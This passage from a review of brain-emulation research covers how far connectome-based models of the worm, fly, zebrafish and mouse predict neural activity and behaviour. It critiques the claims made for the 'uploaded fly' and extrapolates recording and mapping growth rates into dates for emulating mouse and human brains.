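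The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. The minimum number of recorded neurons depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that make it up, rather than on the network's size. A network of 10,000 neurons would therefore need about as many recordings as a network of 1,000 if each network's activity combined 20 patterns. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

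The wiring matters so much partly because it accounts for most of the unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections, counting each direction separately and including connections from a neuron to itself. If each neuron also has two unknown properties, that adds only 2,000 values. Once the wiring is known, the recordings have to determine only those 2,000 values instead of more than a million.

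The researchers applied the method to networks based on two fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that tracks which way an adult's head is pointing. In the head-direction circuit, a single angle describes much of the activity, so the activity has few dimensions. The activity of a whole mouse brain across everything a mouse does could have far more. The simulations also assumed that the student's wiring was correct, but real estimates of synaptic strength would contain the errors described above.

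If the result holds for real brains, researchers could map a mouse's brain without recording all of its neurons. Calcium imaging can already record a million neurons, which might be more than enough if the recordings were faster and reached beyond the cortex. Researchers can also use the theory to choose the most useful neurons to record next.

Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, combined wiring from electron microscopy, measurements of synapses and cell types, and Neuropixels recordings to model about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. After training only on brief responses to moving stripes, the model also gave realistic responses to stripes of different contrast and to natural scenes. This suggests that training on a narrow set of recordings can carry over to new images. But the training changed connection strengths,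 so the result doesn't show that structure alone would have been enough to predict the responses.

### The missing training data

When Kording and colleagues published their proposal in March 2026, no standard dataset combined images of tissue's structure and molecules with controlled tests of the same tissue while it was alive. Their proposal depends on such data, and they call the lack of it the main bottleneck.

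Some projects have part of the data the compiler needs. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that researchers have matched nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the MICrONS recordings to the same neurons in the map. But the data lack most molecules and the currents at individual synapses. The Patch2MAP method comes closer because it combines patch-clamp recordings with images of structure and proteins in the same neurons. For the worm, laboratories have the wiring, the active genes of every cell, and recordings made during stimulation, but Boyden and Körding point out that these came from different animals.

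Without paired data, some modellers assume that a circuit performs a certain task, then adjust the unknown values until their model can perform it. This has worked for part of the fly's visual system, but the values may be wrong for any other task.

Kording and colleagues compare their plan to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They attribute its success mainly to a large, standardised collection of known protein structures and to tests that rewarded predictions for new ones. Biologists spent decades building that collection before AlphaFold learned from it, so the comparison also shows how much work remains.

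The cortical synapse experiment used 61 mice to obtain ten usable pairs of neurons. The compiler must cover hundreds of kinds and states of synapse. If there were 300, and each required only ten pairs, the same yield would require more than 18,000 mice, not counting tests of different drugs or levels of neuromodulators. Manual recording is therefore too slow, but Kording and colleagues say that automated optical systems, which stimulate and measure many cells with light, are approaching the necessary speed.

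They are less confident that laboratories will do the work under current incentives, because a single laboratory gets little credit for producing shared calibration data. They propose that a dedicated institute, consortium or company produce the data, and warn that the field could otherwise end up with "gorgeous maps, but no shared ground truth".

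## What worms, flies, fish and mice have shown

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the worm and the fly, so these animals give some idea of how long it takes to get from a map to a working model. Modellers struggled with the worm for decades after its wiring diagram appeared, but a useful model of the fly's brain came out at the same time as the map. For larval zebrafish and mice, researchers have also built models directly from recordings of neural activity. Nobody has a validated emulation of any of the four animals.

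### The worm after 1986

The diagram White, Brenner and their colleagues published in 1986 listed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions. A computer can easily simulate a circuit of that size, but the worm's behaviour is harder to reproduce than the circuit's size suggests. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm follows chemical and temperature gradients, alternates between roaming and staying put, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm.

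Modellers of the worm C. elegans began with crawling in 1991. In 2005 the Virtual C. elegans project simulated the worm's motor control. Many of the electrical properties it needed had never been measured, so the team used machine learning to approximate them.

OpenWorm, launched in 2011, was more ambitious. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (*OpenWorm*, 2014) describe it as an international collaboration to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The collaborators built the model in modules so that anyone could add data or test a hypothesis. One simulates the neurons, and another a soft body moving through fluid or gel. In a 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, the project's members imagined researchers removing any part of the virtual worm to see what changed.

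The software could do this, but the accuracy of its results would depend on the numbers in the model. Laboratories had recorded the currents through only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm's modellers estimated the others from similar channels in other species. In 2018 signals also ran only from the model's neurons to its body, not back. A worm following a scent turns according to how the scent changes as it moves, and a model without that feedback can't do the same. The virtual worm could crawl, but following gradients and learning remained goals.

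Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, aimed to use optogenetics, then new, to find out what the worm's neurons do. This was closer to input-output mapping, but it started too early, before software could reliably track neurons that shift and deform as the worm moves. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the failure of both projects to immature tools and to the lack of an organisation that could combine imaging, recording, perturbation and modelling.

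The necessary tools arrived over almost four decades:

| Year | What researchers could do in the worm |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Consult a wiring diagram of the whole nervous system |
| 2005 | Control neurons with light |
| 2014 | Film activity throughout the brain, as a proof of concept |
| 2021 | Identify almost every neuron in a living worm by its colour |
| 2023 | Stimulate single neurons throughout the head while filming the others |

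### Stimulating neurons one at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) finally let researchers compare the worm's wiring with the signals that pass through it. The team aimed a laser at one neuron for a third or half a second and filmed the calcium response of the others. After 30 seconds they stimulated another neuron. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, at most about 75 hours in total.

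The 23,433 neuron pairs measured make up 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many of the other pairs passed neither this test nor a separate test for the absence of a connection, so they may still have affected each other.

A signal could reach the second neuron through several others, so the team couldn't compare the response directly with the number of synapses between the pair. Instead, they simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, though, the simulation's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

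This might have been because the strengths and signs were wrong, so the team adjusted both to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and some pairs showed a large response where the simulation predicted almost none.

Part of the difference came from chemicals released outside synapses. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, and a separate study has matched 461 combinations of peptide and receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, though still not well. In normal worms, some of these chemical signals took effect in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow background changes. They can also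 make a connection excitatory when it appears to be inhibitory. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY through glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

The experiment had limits. The worms couldn't move and were less active than normal ones, and calcium signals measure voltage only indirectly. The team's simulation relied on common assumptions about how fast neurons respond, so a better simulation might have matched the measurements more closely. Responses in the same pair of neurons also varied between trials and between worms, sometimes even in sign. Still, the measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, which suggests that it captured real signaling.

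Modellers can now test their work against a map of the real circuit. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), researchers stimulated the neurons of a simulated movement circuit one by one and compared the resulting map with the real one.

### The plan to measure the whole worm

In *To Reverse Engineer an Entire Nervous System* (2023), Haspel and colleagues proposed going further by recording and controlling the worm's neurons in hundreds of thousands of experiments to find out how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. Because worms have similar nervous systems, the researchers would combine data from many animals and use machine learning to fit a simulation of the whole system.

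At the pace of Randi and colleagues, one stimulation every 30 seconds, testing small groups of the worm's neurons is manageable. Three hundred neurons make 44,850 pairs, and stimulating each pair together once would take about 16 days of recording and 560 worms. Testing every group of three would take more than four years of continuous recording, but several laboratories could share the work. As with the fly, testing different states and delays would multiply these times.

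Boyden and Körding support this approach. Each measured input-output function would become one unit in the simulation, much like a unit in an artificial neural network. This would avoid OpenWorm's main difficulty, because modellers could predict what a neuron does without knowing every ion channel in it.

BAAIWorm (2024), from a team in Beijing, simulates the feedback between nervous system, body and environment that OpenWorm lacked. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and connects them to a soft body in a virtual environment, where the simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. *From small brains to smart machines* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind and suggests that it could replace some slow experiments on living worms. That seems premature for questions about the nervous system as a whole, because the model includes less than half of the worm's neurons, and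 reproducing one kind of movement doesn't show that it would respond correctly to a new perturbation.

### A deeper task or late tools

The history of worm research could mean that the task is harder than people thought, or only that the tools and money came late. Sceptics can point to the fitted simulation as support for the first explanation. A laboratory with unlimited money in 1990 could have perfected the wiring diagram and adjusted every synapse in it, but its model would still have missed signals that travel outside the synapses, because a wiring diagram doesn't record them.

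But once the tools existed, a single team found many of the missing signals in about 75 hours of recording. Most of the 37 years between the diagram and the atlas passed before anyone could do the experiment. Money was also short. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the worm still has no focused research organisation (a non-profit set up to carry out one large technical project), although the failures of the early worm projects helped inspire the idea.

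The late arrival of tools therefore explains most of the delay up to 2023, but it won't explain a long delay from now on. Nobody has yet carried out Haspel's experiments at the proposed scale. If someone does, and the resulting model still can't predict how a worm responds to stimulation not tried in the experiments, the sceptics will have much stronger evidence.

### A fly brain with one fitted number

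The fly's history looks very different. In October 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain in the same issue of *Nature* as the wiring diagram it used. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like the toy neuron from earlier. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delay. The model calculates connection strengths from synapse counts and predicted neurotransmitters, as *The cyborg fly* does, and multiplies them all by a single constant. Shiu's team found this constant by trial and error and took the other settings from earlier research. The model leaves out almost everything else in a real brain, including the shapes of the neurons, their different ion channels, neuromodulators and learning.

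The model still made useful predictions. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons respond to other tastes, which can trigger feeding when stimulated, how sweet and bitter tastes interact, and which neurons take part when a fly grooms its antennae. The team compared 164 predictions with experiments, including new ones that used light to stimulate neurons in living flies. About 91 percent of the predictions were correct.

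This is the best evidence so far that wiring can reveal function, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model needs every molecule. But the predictions were easier than those a full input-output map must make. Many were only about whether a neuron would become active or whether activating it would cause a movement, not when it would spike. A model can get these right even if its synaptic strengths are badly wrong, as long as the signal reaches the right place. The percentage also depends on how many of the correct answers were "no". If 80 out of 100 neurons had no effect on feeding, someone who answered "no" every time would score 80 percent.

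Feeding and grooming also suit this kind of model because they are fairly direct reactions to a taste or touch. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a full one, but Shiu's model doesn't represent hunger. A fly's behavior after an hour of experience would be harder to predict than its reaction in the first second after tasting sugar.

The worm's wiring predicted much less than the fly's, partly because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues compared the size of responses across more than 20,000 pairs of neurons, chosen mostly at random, while Shiu and colleagues concentrated on circuits in which experiments had already identified important neurons. Nobody has yet done an experiment like Randi's on a fly's whole brain.

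### Fitting a visual system to its task

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) tried to recover some of what Shiu's model left out. They built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It contained tens of thousands of neurons, but the team assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which reduced the number of unknown values to 734. They used deep learning to adjust these values until the network could detect motion in films.

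The team had not fitted the network to any recordings of neural activity, yet the network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, cells known to respond to movement in a particular direction also did so in the model. The wiring and the task together had apparently ruled out most of the wrong settings. The team calculated that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a few others, as in real brains.

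The method works only where someone knows what the circuit does, and Kording and colleagues warn that the fitted values might not carry over to another task. The fly's visual system is also unusually regular, with the same small circuit repeated across the eye, so the assumption that neurons of one type behave alike would be riskier in the mouse cortex.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Two days later the company published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Shiu, who co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, is Eon's head of engineering.

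Eon had combined several existing models. Shiu's served as the brain, and NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints, served as the body. The program repeated these steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. When the virtual fly touched sugar or collected dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculated how the activity spread.
3. The program read the activity of a few output neurons. Two controlled steering, one controlled forward speed, and others triggered grooming or feeding.
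4. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies turned these signals into movements of the legs and other joints.

The brain model therefore did not compute the movements for walking. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands from the brain into coordinated steps, and Eon's model included none of them. A fly also has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon's team used only a few output neurons and chose by hand how strongly they affected the body. The team also ran Lappalainen's visual model, but they described its activity as "decorative" because it barely affected the simulated fly's behaviour. In the sense defined earlier, the video showed a simulation of walking, not an emulation.

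In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), several scientists objected that Eon had released no paper or code that would let others check its work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted the company to compare the virtual fly's behaviour with real data. Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the number. It matches the score of Shiu's model, so it probably describes how well that model, which has no body, predicted the results of feeding and grooming experiments, not how well the virtual fly behaves.

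Shiu's model includes crude estimates of neurotransmitters and connection strengths, although Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrongly criticized it for lacking both. Nayebi was right on the broader point that the model is far from a faithful copy of a fly's brain. Shiu later told The Transmitter, for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

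The more serious objection is that the video can't show whether the connectome matters. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon could have replaced the brain with a few rules, such as "if dusty, groom", and the result would have looked much the same. A simulated fly can move realistically without any connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to copy real flies' movements.

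Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team made the same point with an experiment. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained the artificial networks between them until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't have contained knowledge of how to use them. Reviewers of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, thought the warning was important but asked for more tests. The team hadn't checked whether a random or shuffled network would do equally well, and one reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm. The method also differed from Eon's, since Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, while Eon says its team set it by hand.

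The shuffling test would be useful for any model of this kind. If researchers randomly rewire the connectome and the virtual animal behaves just as well, its behaviour isn't evidence for the wiring. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies called for agreed definitions and measures of success so that the field can judge such claims.

The same problem came up again in September 2026, when Janelia and Google released the map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing video games, including Doom and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single song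 and made little use of visual input. The new map includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked, so researchers can now try to simulate the missing step. Mineault still considers a complete loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

### Forecasting activity in a fish

In larval zebrafish, researchers can test a program's predictions against neural activity rather than behaviour. ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to various visual scenes. Researchers give a program a short stretch of this activity, have it predict every neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds, and compare the prediction with the recording.

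The first programs did better than simple guesses, such as each neuron's average activity, but their forecasts became less accurate further ahead. The benchmark's creators saw plenty of room for improvement. Forecasts for the worm have a similar limit. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Simeon and colleagues that combined recordings from 284 worms. Its networks predicted activity fairly well for up to about 20 seconds, but not for much longer.

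Much of the success of these 20- or 30-second forecasts could come from the slowness of the signal. If a neuron's brightness falls by 20 percent with each frame, a program can predict the next frame quite well from the last one, without any information about the neuron's inputs. A good forecast may also depend on what the fish sees next, which the program can't always predict from past activity.

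Forecasting activity is also different from finding a neuron's input-output function. From passive recordings alone, a program can learn that one neuron becomes active after another without learning whether the earlier one drives the later one. The forecasts could count as evidence of a causal map only if they held up when neurons were perturbed.

ZAPBench's main advantage is that researchers are also mapping the wiring of the fish whose brain activity was recorded. When the map is ready, they can add it to the forecasting programs and see how much it helps, which no one has been able to do for a whole vertebrate brain. Results from smaller parts of the zebrafish nervous system are already encouraging. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a model based on wiring accurately predicted activity in the circuit that controls eye position, and other models with virtual bodies reproduced the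 way a fish swims along with a moving scene.

### A mouse's responses to films

In the mouse, the most successful models have needed no data on the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, showed films to several mice while recording neurons in their visual cortex with calcium imaging. They trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's response from the film. The network also received the mouse's gaze direction, its pupil size and whether it was running, since these affect the response.

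Most of the network was shared between mice, and only a small part was specific to each neuron. For a new mouse, the team could keep the shared part and fit only the rest, which took much less data. The network also predicted responses to kinds of images it hadn't seen in training, such as moving dots and noise patterns. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more films of the same kind.

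Wang's model is a literal input-output map. It takes the film as input and outputs the neurons' responses, and the network in between doesn't have to resemble a brain. But its input is what reaches the mouse's eyes, while the input-output function defined earlier depends on the signals that reach a particular neuron. The retina, several other brain regions and thousands of neighbouring cells lie between the two, and Wang's network treats them all as a single step.

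This matters little for predicting how a neuron will respond to a new film, but it matters a great deal for emulating a brain. The predicted neurons in Wang's model don't send signals to one another, so deleting one would leave the predictions for the others unchanged. In a real brain, silencing a neuron can change the activity of every cell it connects to.

The model also covers only neurons that a microscope can record, at the time resolution of calcium imaging, and does not cover what the visual cortex sends to the rest of the brain. A similar model of a region deep in the brain would first need recordings from that region. It would also need a list of inputs, which is much harder to provide for memory or planning than for vision.

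One result of the work could help with mapping preserved tissue. The team also fitted the model to the MICrONS mouse, whose visual cortex researchers had both recorded and mapped. The values the model learned for each neuron predicted features of its anatomy, including its cell type and, to some extent, which neurons it connected to. The compiler proposed by Kording and colleagues would have to work in the opposite direction, predicting function from structure. Wang's result shows that the two are related in mammalian cortex and not only in flies, but it doesn't prove that such a compiler is possible.

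### How far models lag behind tools

The first useful model of the fly brain came almost immediately after the wiring diagram, because Shiu's model needed little else. Researchers could also check it against results from decades of work on feeding and grooming. Far fewer such results exist for most of the mouse brain, so a mouse model might be just as quick to build once a map appears, but far harder to test.

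Wang's network and the ZAPBench forecasts suggest that machine learning can now turn recordings into predictions soon after the recordings are made. OpenWorm's modellers had neither the data nor the methods to do this in 2011. If recordings were all that an emulation lacked, the remaining delay would depend almost entirely on how quickly recording tools improve.

The worm's history suggests a longer lag for a model that has to predict the effects of perturbations. It took 37 years to get from the wiring to a broad map of how the neurons affect one another, and the model still doesn't exist. A mouse project could avoid some of that wait because optogenetics, calcium imaging and machine learning have already been invented. But Randi and colleagues could reach nearly every neuron in a worm's head, and no existing instrument can do that in a mouse. Unless one is developed, mouse researchers will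 have to learn the rules from tissue samples and smaller animals, and no one has yet shown in any of the four species that this works for a whole brain.

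## What dates the growth rates imply

No existing instrument can reach every neuron in a mouse's brain. One way to estimate when one will is to measure how fast earlier instruments improved and extrapolate. Researchers have fitted several trends to much the same data, and the dates they imply for a mouse range from the 2050s to the 2120s.

### Neurons recorded at once

Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that over five decades the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, reports that they calculated a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years from 56 studies. Stevenson and Kording predicted that at that pace, physiologists would be recording about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years.

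Those 15 years have passed, and electrodes can now record more neurons than predicted. Several Neuropixels probes in one mouse can record a few thousand. At the old pace of one doubling every seven years, the number would double about twice in 15 years, so the prediction implies a starting point of roughly 250 neurons. Growing from 250 to 3,000 in that time means doubling about every four years.

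Stevenson keeps a running count of new recordings, and Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years. In xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), Mineault reported that Stevenson had since lowered his estimate to six years, but his own fit to the electrode data gave 4.5. The difference is largely due to the statistical method. The usual method gives every study equal weight, whether it recorded five neurons or 3,000, while Mineault's gives more weight to large recordings. Those are mostly recent, so his method produces a shorter doubling time if progress is speeding up. When he let the growth rate change over the decades, he got a doubling time of 3.6 years for 2021. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions.

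For imaging, Mineault's estimate was just under two years, though he warned that it could "swing wildly" as more data came in.

Going from 3,000 neurons to all 70 million in a mouse brain takes 14.5 doublings, and going to all 86 billion in a human brain takes 24.8. The table shows how long that would take at each growth rate.

| Doubling time | Basis | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording, electrodes | 102 years | 173 years |
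| 5.6 years | Stevenson's later analysis, slowest result | 81 years | 139 years |
| 4.5 years | xcorr, electrodes, constant pace | 65 years | 111 years |
| 3.6 years | xcorr, electrodes, pace in 2021 | 52 years | 89 years |
| 2 years | xcorr, imaging | 29 years | 50 years |

The bottom row combines the pace of imaging with the starting point of electrodes. Imaging has reached a million neurons in a mouse, though that recording was too slow to separate spikes. At two years per doubling, imaging would cover the remaining 69 million in about 12 years. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review by physicists, cautions that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied, so a simple chart of the largest recordings leaves a lot out.

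In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues concluded that the seven-year trend had held for electrodes and that calcium imaging had grown faster, with some loss of speed, signal quality or depth. They extrapolated that researchers might record every neuron in a mouse's brain "between two decades and a century from now", or between about 2041 and 2121, a range that includes both sides of the dispute.

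### Counting speed as well as neurons

A fairer measure is the number of neurons multiplied by how often the instrument samples each one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings improved about a hundredfold by this measure between 2008 and 2025, doubling every 2.6 years.

The million-neuron recording in mice produced 2 million measurements a second. Schons sets the target at 200 samples a second from every neuron, which is 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a person. The sums are:

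Mouse: 14 billion ÷ 2 million = 7,000, or 12.8 doublings, or about 33 years

H: 17.2 trillion ÷ 2 million = 8.6 million, or 23 doublings, or about 59 years

Counting from 2025, that puts the mouse in the late 2050s and the human in the 2080s.

Raising the target from 200 to 1,000 samples per neuron per second would add only about six years to these dates. The growth rate matters much more, and Zanichelli and colleagues give two. In a summary of their findings, they say that the capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which is a doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, reaching the target would take 55 years for the mouse and 99 for the human.

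Both rates could be right if progress has sped up, since fivefold growth per decade would have produced only a fifteenfold increase between 2008 and 2025. But the hundredfold figure is a round number that covers only 17 years and combines recordings from different animals. If the real increase was fiftyfold, the doubling time would be three years and the mouse would take 38 years.

For small brains, the choice of growth rate hardly affects the date. The best voltage recording in a larval zebrafish, from 2023, met the target of 200 samples a second for a quarter to a third of its neurons. Reaching 90 percent would take fewer than two doublings, or four to five years from 2023 at the faster growth rate and six to eight at the slower one. Both rates therefore reach the target by about 2031.

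### Where the lines could stop

According to Musacchio, Stevenson and Kording recognized that obstacles could slow the growth they extrapolated, and they listed displaced tissue, toxicity, bleaching and spike sorting as limits. They acknowledged that extending the line to a whole human brain sounded absurd, but added that similar predictions about computers once had too.

The heat limit described earlier shows roughly where one of the growth trends might stop. With 40 milliwatts of added power and at least 0.1 nanojoules per measurement, two-photon imaging of a mouse's brain could make at most 400 million measurements a second, 200 times the current record. If imaging improves at the faster rate, it will reach that ceiling in about 20 years, and capacity will still need to grow 35-fold. If each measurement takes 12 laser pulses, as in one of the experiments Marblestone and colleagues cite,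 it will reach the ceiling in about ten years. After that, the dates for a mouse and a human would depend on someone inventing a different method, and the growth rate can't be used to predict when that will happen.

One reason for optimism is that the trend has already continued through several changes of technology. Researchers moved from single wires to bundles and then to silicon probes, and xcorr attributes much of the progress in imaging to cheap light sensors developed for mobile phones and telecommunications. This history is a good reason to expect better cameras and denser probes, but a weaker one to expect a way round heat and scattered light, because those limits come from the brain itself and the phone industry has no reason to work on them.

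The lines also cover only recording. Urai and colleagues left optogenetics and neuromodulators out of their review, but input-output mapping needs both. Researchers could not run most of the causal tests with an instrument that recorded every neuron but could stimulate only a few thousand.

Recording more neurons doesn't bring a proportional gain in understanding, either. Stevenson and Kording also tested how well models could predict a neuron's spikes, using recordings from motor and visual cortex. Models that treated each neuron separately didn't improve as the number of recorded neurons grew. Models that included interactions between neurons did, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. If going from 100 neurons to 200 improved such a model's score by one point, going from 200 to 400 would add only one more. Exponential growth in the number of recorded neurons would therefore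 improve predictions only linearly. Stevenson and Kording expected even this improvement to level off once a recording included most of a neuron's inputs, though by then the model would have most of the information it needed.

### When a map becomes affordable

The cost of mapping wiring diagrams fell from about $16,500 per neuron in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving every 5.3 years. If that rate continued, the cost would reach $1 per neuron in about 2060.

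When a whole brain could be mapped depends on the budget and on what a neuron costs to map today. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents. The table shows when a map would fit each budget, assuming the cost keeps halving every 5.3 years.

| Brain and budget | If a neuron costs $100 today | If it costs $1,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, $1 billion | 2040 | 2057 |
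| Human, $100 billion | 2059 | 2077 |
| Human, $10 billion | 2077 | 2094 |
| Human, $1 billion | 2094 | 2112 |

With ten times more money, a map arrives about 18 years sooner. The 2040 date for a mouse map is close to the timeline of 10 to 15 years that the McGovern Institute cites, and even the latest date for a human map is less than a century away.

PATHFINDER shows how quickly these dates can change. By the estimates given earlier, a mouse map made with it would cost about $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. At the historical rate of decline, the cost would then fall to $1 billion in two to five years, rather than in 2040 or 2057. If the software works as well on a whole brain as it did in Google's test, this one tool will have saved a decade or more. No one could have predicted this from the trend line, because it is based on two prices 39 years apart, the first of them for tracing a worm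 by hand.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect much faster progress than the historical average. Their chart shows the cost falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030. To fall that far from $100 in five years, the cost would have to halve every nine months, about seven times as fast as it has historically.

Automatic proofreading alone wouldn't be enough. If proofreading accounts for $90 of the $100, an 84-fold reduction would bring it down to about $1, but preparing, imaging and processing the tissue would still cost $10. Those steps would also have to become at least ten times cheaper.

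This is plausible for a second or third map of a small brain. Schons expects another fly map to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars once software does nearly all the proofreading. At $200,000, it would cost about $1.40 per neuron. The laboratory would already own its microscopes, which are a large part of the cost of a first map. The first mouse map would cost more per neuron, about $3 if the total were $200 million.

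Kording and colleagues describe the trends in recording and mapping as diverging. Data from electrical recordings grew less than fourfold while the imaging of preserved tissue improved far more. If these trends continue, researchers will have a mouse's wiring diagram long before they can record all its neurons. The date of a complete input-output map will then depend on whether researchers can infer function from structure, and nobody has a growth rate for progress on that problem.

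### A forecast that includes the science

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to include that missing step. A Monte Carlo model replaces each unknown with a range of possible values, picks from those ranges at random many thousands of times, and counts the results. In each of Sandberg's 100,000 imagined futures, a human emulation had to wait for three things:

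- computers powerful enough to run it, on a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion
- a way to scan a whole brain, which took about ten years from the start of serious work
- enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model, which could take much longer

The emulation arrived when the slowest of the three was ready. In the futures where it arrived, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 percent before 2040. Schons's late 2040s would therefore fall in the earliest quarter of Sandberg's dates.

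Computing arrived last in 56 percent of the simulated futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. When Sandberg used an older set of computer prices, the median date moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of futures in which computers never became good enough rose from a fifth to about half. Today's brain models are limited more by a lack of data than by computing power, so Sandberg's model probably gave too much weight to computing. Removing the computing requirement could only make the dates earlier.

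A sceptic would object to a different part of the model, where Sandberg assumed that serious scanning work would begin within 30 years and that the time needed for the neuroscience would typically vary by about 30 years. The model therefore nearly rules out a wait of several centuries by assumption. Sandberg had no data from which to estimate how long the neuroscience would take, and wrote that researchers could identify comparable projects only once they knew what kind of problem it was. He described the model as mostly a way of combining his own guesses, and advised readers to take its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

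### What neuroscientists expect

Most of the forecasts so far come from people who build the tools or study emulation. *What are memories made of?* (2025), by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, reports a survey of neuroscientists more generally. It was the first formal survey of their views on how the brain physically stores long-term memories, and it included questions about whether and when anyone could create an emulation from a preserved brain.

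The participants gave even odds that this would be possible by the following dates. For comparison, the table includes forecasts by Schons and Sandberg.

| Forecast | Smallest brain considered | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of neuroscientists, even odds | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, optimistic estimate | 2029 to 2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | late 2040s |
| Sandberg, even odds if it ever happens | none | none | 2064 |

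The neuroscientists are much less optimistic than Schons, but their answers don't support "centuries" either. They put human brain emulation a century after the survey. An emulation needs more than a map, so they presumably expect the mapping to be finished sooner.

They also don't seem to have reasoned from a growth rate. A mouse has about 230,000 times as many neurons as a worm, yet their estimates for the two are only 20 years apart, which would require a doubling about every 13 months. A person has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, yet those estimates are 60 years apart, or almost six years per doubling. The participants may think the hardest step is learning to emulate any brain at all, and that a mouse would follow fairly quickly after a worm. They may have allowed extra time for people because researchers can't do the same experiments on people as on mice.

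The even odds also hide a lot of disagreement. The participants' median estimate of the chance of extracting memories from a preserved brain was 40 percent, but individual answers varied widely, with some sign that they fell into two groups. If they did, a date halfway between the groups may match neither one's view. A majority thought that memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, not in molecular details, but participants didn't agree on which physical features are critical. Their background and expertise explained little of the disagreement.

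### Money and people

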